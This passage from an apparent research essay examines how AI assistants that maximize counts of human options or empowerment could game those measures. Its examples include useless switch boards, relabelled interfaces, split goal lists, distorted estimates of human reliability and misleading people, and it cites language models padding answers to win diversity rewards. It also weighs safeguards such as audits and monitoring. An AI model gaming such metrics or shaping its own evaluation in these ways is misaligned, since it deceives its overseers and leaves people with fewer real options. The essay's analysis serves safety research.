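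These results are good evidence that people often use "freedom of choice" to mean the number of options, at least for short menus. They don't show that people would prefer menu A to menu B, because nobody compared a long list of near-duplicates with a short, varied one. No menu had more than three hospitals. Each hospital was also presented as a pair of numbers, which may have made the hospitals easier to count than to imagine.

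The wording of the question had a much larger effect than similarity did. Most people said three mediocre hospitals gave more freedom than one excellent hospital, but most also said the plan with the excellent hospital was better. An AI that learned from the answers about freedom would add very bad hospitals to people's menus. The answers about plans are closer to what people would want from an assistant, but they mix the value of having a choice with the quality of the best option.

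### Different people and different purposes

An average of several people's judgments can be wrong for all of them. Suppose a commuter counts trains at 8:00 and 8:05 as two options (a similarity of 0), and a tourist counts them as one (a similarity of 1). Averaging the similarities gives 0.5, which Leinster's formula converts to 1.33 options. That matches neither person's count, nor the average of their counts, which is 1.5.

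People also disagree about entailment, though it looks more like a matter of logic than of taste. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) uses a dataset in which 100 people judged each pair of sentences, and seeks to explain their disagreement, measured as the entropy of the labels "entails", "contradicts" and "neither". An AI could keep a record of such disagreement instead of the majority's answer, and be less confident about merging two futures when people disagree about them.

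Another approach is to have one person define the categories. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) trains an agent to find varied behaviours that a human overseer would place in one of several relevant categories. Everything else goes into a single "irrelevant" category. This excludes meaningless variation, but it would also merge valuable behaviours the overseer hadn't thought of.

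The same two answers can count as different for one purpose and not for another. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give good answers that differ from one another, using a classifier built from the *NoveltyBench* labels to judge the differences. When they asked the model four times where to shop for a leather wallet, it recommended the brand Bellroy twice, with different reasons. They regard those two answers as meaningfully distinct. Someone who wanted to compare reasons would agree, but someone who only wanted the name of a shop would count them as one answer.

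Expertise has a similar effect when it reveals consequences that others overlook. For their own purposes, the restorer and the commuter draw better distinctions than a stranger would, but a tourist has no use for those distinctions. An AI that doesn't know the purpose could count the options separately for each plausible purpose and average the counts. It would still need a list of purposes and their probabilities, much like the weighted family of goals that Heitzig and Potham consider.

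## How an AI can inflate the count

Mistakes about which futures are alike do more damage when an AI maximizes the count than when someone merely reads it. Gaming means raising a measured count without giving the person more of what the count was meant to track. An inflated count can arise in three ways, which call for different remedies:

- The designer picks a poor representation. If the model has a separate state for each seat colour, an AI that compares two railways will overrate the one with more colours.
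- The AI seeks out whatever a fixed representation overrates. An AI that runs a railway might repaint the seats because paint is the cheapest way to raise the score.
- The AI influences the representation. If it helps to decide what counts as a separate option, it can turn one train into eight without buying any paint.

Searching for high scores makes rare errors much more likely to matter. Suppose each situation an AI could bring about has a 1% chance of looking far better than it is. If the AI picks the highest-scoring of 100 such situations, it ends up with an overrated one 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with 1% if it picked at random.

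### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which an AI that maximizes empowerment leaves a person unable to attain any of their goals. In effect, the person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of the rooms. The hall also has seven toggle switches that change nothing except their own positions. A robot can make either the doors or the switches respond to the person, but not both. The person has three steps.

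| What responds | Possible trajectories | Empowerment | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 8³ = 512 | 9 bits | None |
| Doors | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 bits | All four |

With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait, which gives eight choices at each step. With the doors, they can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall. Empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of trajectories, and the board allows more of them, so the robot activates the board.

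Choosing among four rooms takes only 2 bits. The other 1.7 bits of the doors' score come from choosing when to enter, which none of the goals depends on. Over ten steps, the doors' score would rise to 5.4 bits and the board's to 30. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that human goals are few and coarse compared with the world. For example, people care whether a room is clean but not where each particle of dust is.

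The board also scores higher when only final states are counted. In three steps, the person can leave any set of up to three switches flipped, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 arrangements, or 6 bits. The doors lead to five final positions, or 2.3 bits. Even a board with two switches allows 27 trajectories in three steps, more than the doors' 13.

The example does depend on the robot having to choose. If it could activate the doors and the switches together, empowerment would give it no reason to block the doors. But an assistant with limited time or money often has to choose what to work on.

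Individual power avoids the mistake if no goal in the family concerns the switches. The doors then score log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while the board makes no goal attainable. But Heitzig and Potham propose in their appendix to make every state a goal, which would put the board ahead again, with 64 attainable final states to the doors' five.

An AI could inflate the count even without the board. Suppose a person has eight buttons that do nothing, and the AI writes down which ones they press, in order. If this log is part of the state, three presses can lead to 512 different states, and the person's empowerment is again 9 bits.

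### Interfaces that deliver the wrong thing

Goal revelation, the amount an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, has a different weakness. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the chosen drink 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. Someone then swaps the drinks inside, and people keep pressing the button labelled with the drink they want. The table uses the figures that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give for this kind of interface, except for the empowerment scores and the last row, which follow from their formulas.

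| Measure | Working machine | Swapped machine |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Chance of getting the drink one wants | 90% | 0% |
| Floor from individual power | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Floor from records of use | 0.65 bits | 0.86 bits |

An observer who knows about the swap learns as much from seeing coffee as they used to learn from seeing tea. Empowerment is also unchanged, because the buttons determine the drink as reliably as before.

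The last row shows a problem with using that floor to monitor a system. The floor depends on how far people's success rate is from the chance rate, 45% here, in either direction. People never succeed with the swapped machine, which is far from chance, so that machine gets the higher score. A company would also need to check the success rate itself.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, discuss the same problem for keyboards. Randomly reassigning the keys doesn't change how much information key presses carry into the text, since each key still produces one character, but it makes typing much harder. Their remedy assumes that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive. They score an interface by

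I(state; command) + I(command; next state | state)

The first term is high when the person's commands vary overall but are predictable from the situation. If the term only penalized unpredictable commands, an interface could exploit it by frustrating people into giving the same command every time.

Reddy and colleagues checked the score on 540,000 examples of people typing by eye gaze, controlling simulated robot arms and playing Lunar Lander. Its average rank correlation with success at the task was 0.43. They then trained an interface on the score while 12 people used a mouse whose movements the software had rotated by a random angle. In under 30 minutes, training produced interfaces that worked much better than random rotations. But training tended to settle on either a normal mouse or one that moved the cursor in the opposite direction.

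The inverted mouse resembles the swapped drinks machine, but people easily compensated for the inversion. The harm from relabelling therefore depends on whether the person can learn the new labels, which is easier with an inverted mouse than with a scrambled keyboard. Being able to learn them doesn't help someone who has only one attempt.

The score could also penalize real help. In one set of Lunar Lander data, a copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. When the researchers measured the effect of commands over one step, higher scores correlated with worse performance. Over the whole episode, higher scores correlated with better performance, because a player who hasn't crashed can still influence where the craft goes. Choosing the time span therefore requires knowing when the person wants their commands to take effect.

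### Cheap ways to raise each count

A plain count of options rewards trivial variants. Suppose that in 100 hours an AI could either restore one bus route or introduce 100 new seat colours. Restoring the route would add one option to the count, while the colours would add 100. The AI would even raise the count by scrapping a working bus if the money paid for two more colours.

Measures that use evenness can reward an AI for spoiling a person's favourite option. Suppose a traveller takes the train 80% of the time and the bus and the bicycle 10% each, which gives a score of 1.9 on the Hill number of order 1. If the AI delays the train enough that the traveller uses all three equally, the score rises to 3. If the AI cancels the train and the traveller uses the bus and the bicycle equally, the score rises to 2.

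An AI can raise a similarity-based score by varying the options along whichever dimension is easiest to change. For example, the trains at 8:00, 8:05 and 8:10 had a maximum diversity of 1.08 with time measured in hours. Moving two of them to 16:00 and midnight would raise the score to almost 3 without adding a train. But a commuter who has to be at work by nine would then have one useful train instead of three.

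Duplicates at the extremes can also raise the average distance. If four options are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between two of them is 0.56. If two identical options sit at each end instead, the average rises to 0.67, although only two distinct options remain.

An AI can most easily raise a goal count through easy goals that are split into many similar entries. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of attaining each of three goals: finding a home, seeing a doctor and getting a job. The list also has fifty goals for sending a message, one for each style of wording, each with a 90% chance of success. At ζ = 2, which squares each probability, making the three major goals certain adds 3 × (1 − 0.25) = 2.25 to the sum. Making the fifty message goals certain adds 50 × (1 − 0.81) = 9.5, so the AI would work on the messages.

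An over-optimistic model of the person inflates individual power even if the list of goals is right. In Heitzig and Potham's menu example, β describes how reliably a person picks the option they want. Suppose β is 2, but the AI estimates it as 4.

| Menu | Sum the AI expects | Actual sum | Actual chance of picking the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 options | 5.0 | 2.1 | 60% |
| 54 options | 13.9 | 0.8 | 12% |

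The AI would offer 54 options and expect the person to do very well, but the person would usually pick the wrong one and would have been better off with six.

### Experiments with diversity scores

Experiments with language models provide evidence of gaming. Training a model with rewards often makes it repeat a few answers, so researchers sometimes add a bonus for variety. This bonus is analogous to the count, with answers in place of options.

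Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, had a model answer each question several times and compared the embeddings of the answers. Their diversity score is the determinant of the similarity matrix. For two answers with similarity z, the score is 1 − z², so it is 0 for duplicates and 1 for answers with zero similarity. For larger groups, it is close to 0 if any two answers are near-duplicates, however different the rest are.

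The researchers first trained the model on school mathematics problems with a reward based only on the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins, then went on to an unrelated question about powers of 5. The extra text raised the diversity score without affecting the reward for a correct answer.

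The researchers then tried multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the question and the answer, so that irrelevant text would score lower. The model learned to add text that was only superficially related to the question. In one answer, after correctly adding up Bobby's lunch and coffee breaks, it invented a new problem about how long Bobby walks his dog. This stopped when they used a reward model, a separate network that rates the entire answer.

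The same paper shows what happens when a score rewards average distance. The researchers trained three versions of a model to recommend a city to visit and asked each for 100 recommendations. The last column gives the Hill number of order 2, calculated from their results.

| Training | Cities named | Most frequent recommendations | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity bonus | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 1.1 |
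| Average distance | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 | 2.6 |
| Determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 3.4 |

With average distance, two cities received 85% of the recommendations, much like the duplicates at each end of the scale. The determinant did better, raising the number of cities recommended from 4 to 11, but seven of the 11 appeared only once, so the improvement was smaller than it looks.

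Other methods give credit for variety only to answers that pass a quality test. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) explains that being different is much easier than being right, especially on hard problems. Its method restricts the diversity bonus to correct answers and gradually reduces it during training. *ExTra* (2026) also rewards novelty only in correct answers. *GARDO* (2025) applies a similar rule to image generation, so a model can't raise its score by producing strange or low-quality pictures.

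But Chen and colleagues' model also gave correct answers before adding the irrelevant text, so a test that checked only the final answer would have missed the exploit. To work, the test has to cover everything that can affect the diversity score.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a broader test. For each question, a reward model rates five answers from a frozen copy of the original model, and those ratings set the standard new answers must meet to earn a diversity bonus. The method also penalizes answers that are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted. When the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 distinct shades and the original named 18. A painter might regard these as 40 options, but someone choosing a train seat probably wouldn't. A quality test can check that each answer is a shade of blue, but not whether another shade is worth having.

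Taxonomy offers a looser parallel. Where legal protection depends on species status, recognizing a population as a species could bring it more protection without any change in the animals. Isaac and colleagues' complaint about taxonomic inflation shows how reclassification can raise a count, but it doesn't show that biologists split species to obtain protection. An auditor of an AI's count would have to examine the reasons for a split, because some increases, like part of the growth in the list of primates, reflect real differences that the old categories missed.

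### When the AI influences the representation

An AI can game the count more easily if it helps write the list of goals. Suppose a person can attain four goals for certain, so their individual power is 2 bits. The AI closes off three of them and divides the remaining one, "have lunch", into 16 dishes, all of which the person can get. The score rises to 4 bits, although the person has lost three goals.

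Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a robot maximizing goal attainment could game its choice of goals. Their November 2026 paper does not test this failure or a possible repair, but they announce a companion manuscript on both. Heitzig and Potham see the same danger, warning that the training of the AI's world model, its level of detail and its choice of goals could each lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave. In the menu example, an AI that could influence its own estimate of β would get a higher score by believing that people rarely make mistakes.

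Predictions can also make themselves come true. Suppose an AI predicts that a traveller will always take the train, so it gives the bus almost no weight and cancels it to save money. The traveller then takes the train every day, and the new data seem to confirm the prediction. Heitzig and Potham suggest testing the AI's predictive model with counterfactual questions, such as what the traveller would do if the bus were still running.

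An AI can still influence weights learned from people if it writes the questionnaire. It could divide whatever it can easily supply into more features, which would raise their combined weight, as happened with job security in the study that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb described.

The AI might also change what people believe. Heitzig and Potham concede that their robot could mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped those people attain more goals. This would not be gaming in the narrow sense, because the people really would attain more, but few would want an assistant that did this. They suggest a penalty on the gap between people's beliefs and the AI's model of human behaviour, but this would discourage lying only to the extent that the model is accurate.

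### Safeguards and their costs

Fixing the representation beforehand prevents the AI from redefining what counts, but the AI can still exploit the existing definitions, as the robot with the toggle board did. A fixed representation also goes out of date. If a traveller learns to drive or a new tram line opens, the new options may not count. The designer could revise the representation at set times using data that the AI did not influence, but such data become harder to find as people rely on the AI more.

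Another safeguard is to require agreement across several representations. For example, a designer could score the robot's choice with one representation that records the switches and another that omits them.

| Score | Switches respond | Doors respond |
|---|---|---|
| Switches recorded | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Switches ignored | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Average | 4.5 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Lower of the two | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |

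Averaging still favours the board because one large error outweighs the correct score. Taking the lower score fixes this, but then an option earns credit only if every representation distinguishes it. If one representation records only the person's location, the AI gets no credit for restoring a telephone line. If every representation merges the blue seats with the others, none will distinguish the quiet carriage.

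For a side-effect penalty, the cautious choice would be to use the largest penalty that any representation gives. That could stop the AI from doing anything useful, because almost any action removes some option in a sufficiently detailed representation.

Limited optimization reduces how strongly the AI pursues the score. Heitzig and Potham's robot picks each action with a probability proportional to

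2^(b × score)

where b sets how strongly it favours high scores. They recommend choosing b with the possibility of errors in the metric in mind. If the robot applied this rule to the empowerment scores of 9 and 3.70 bits, it would choose the board 97.5% of the time at b = 1 and 59% at b = 0.1. But the lower setting also weakens the robot's response to real improvements. It would choose an action that was truly 1 bit better 67% of the time at b = 1, and only 52% of the time at b = 0.1.

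Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied a constant that limits how much the model can gain from diversity. On general instructions, cutting the constant to a tenth of its normal value doubled the share of distinct words, from 0.28 to 0.57, but lowered the average quality rating from 6.56 to 3.44. When they also halved the weight of the diversity bonus, the share of distinct words was 0.34 and the quality rating was 6.04, a smaller gain in variety with a much smaller loss of quality.

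*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dropping the diversity bonus. It argues that such bonuses often use rough measures that can rank behaviours wrongly, and that variety should instead follow from uncertainty about the reward. Suppose an AI can offer a traveller two options, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they need a train, 30% a bus and 20% a bicycle. Offering a train and a bus would meet the need 80% of the time, while offering two trains with different seat colours would meet it 50% of the time. The second train adds nothing unless the AI thinks seat colour might matter. However, this approach relies on the AI's beliefs about what the traveller wants, and the AI could inflate its expected success by distorting them.

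Human audits can catch exploits that a formula misses, if the inflation is large enough. Suppose an AI reports a long list of options and an auditor checks ten at random. If 20% of the list is worthless, the auditor has an 89% chance of finding at least one worthless option. If only 2% is worthless, the chance is 18%. The auditor also has to recognize a worthless option, which is hard when people disagree about what matters.

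Using a language model as the auditor instead of a person is cheaper but less reliable. Chen and colleagues asked people and a language model which of two models gave more varied answers to 18 prompts. On average, both rated the model trained for diversity as more varied. The correlation between the two sets of published scores is only about 0.4, although the researchers describe it as high. The language model was therefore reasonably good at identifying which model was more varied overall, but poor at judging individual prompts.

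An auditor can test options more directly by assigning people random goals and seeing whether they can attain them. One person trying to enter a room would expose the toggle board, and a few people ordering tea would expose the swapped machine. Such tests take time, and they are unsuitable for rare or irreversible options, such as resigning from a job, which nobody should have to do just to show that it is possible.

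Using a measure to monitor an AI but not to train it gives the AI no incentive to inflate the figure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise this for their lower bound, which is based on records of use. But this approach also gives the AI no reason to preserve options, and it may reveal a loss only after people have suffered it.

A company can undermine this separation even without training on the measure directly. If it tests 100 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest score, it selects for inflated scores, as the AI did when it chose among 100 situations. Checking the selected version with a measure not used in the selection would reduce this problem, unless the company kept trying new versions until one passed.
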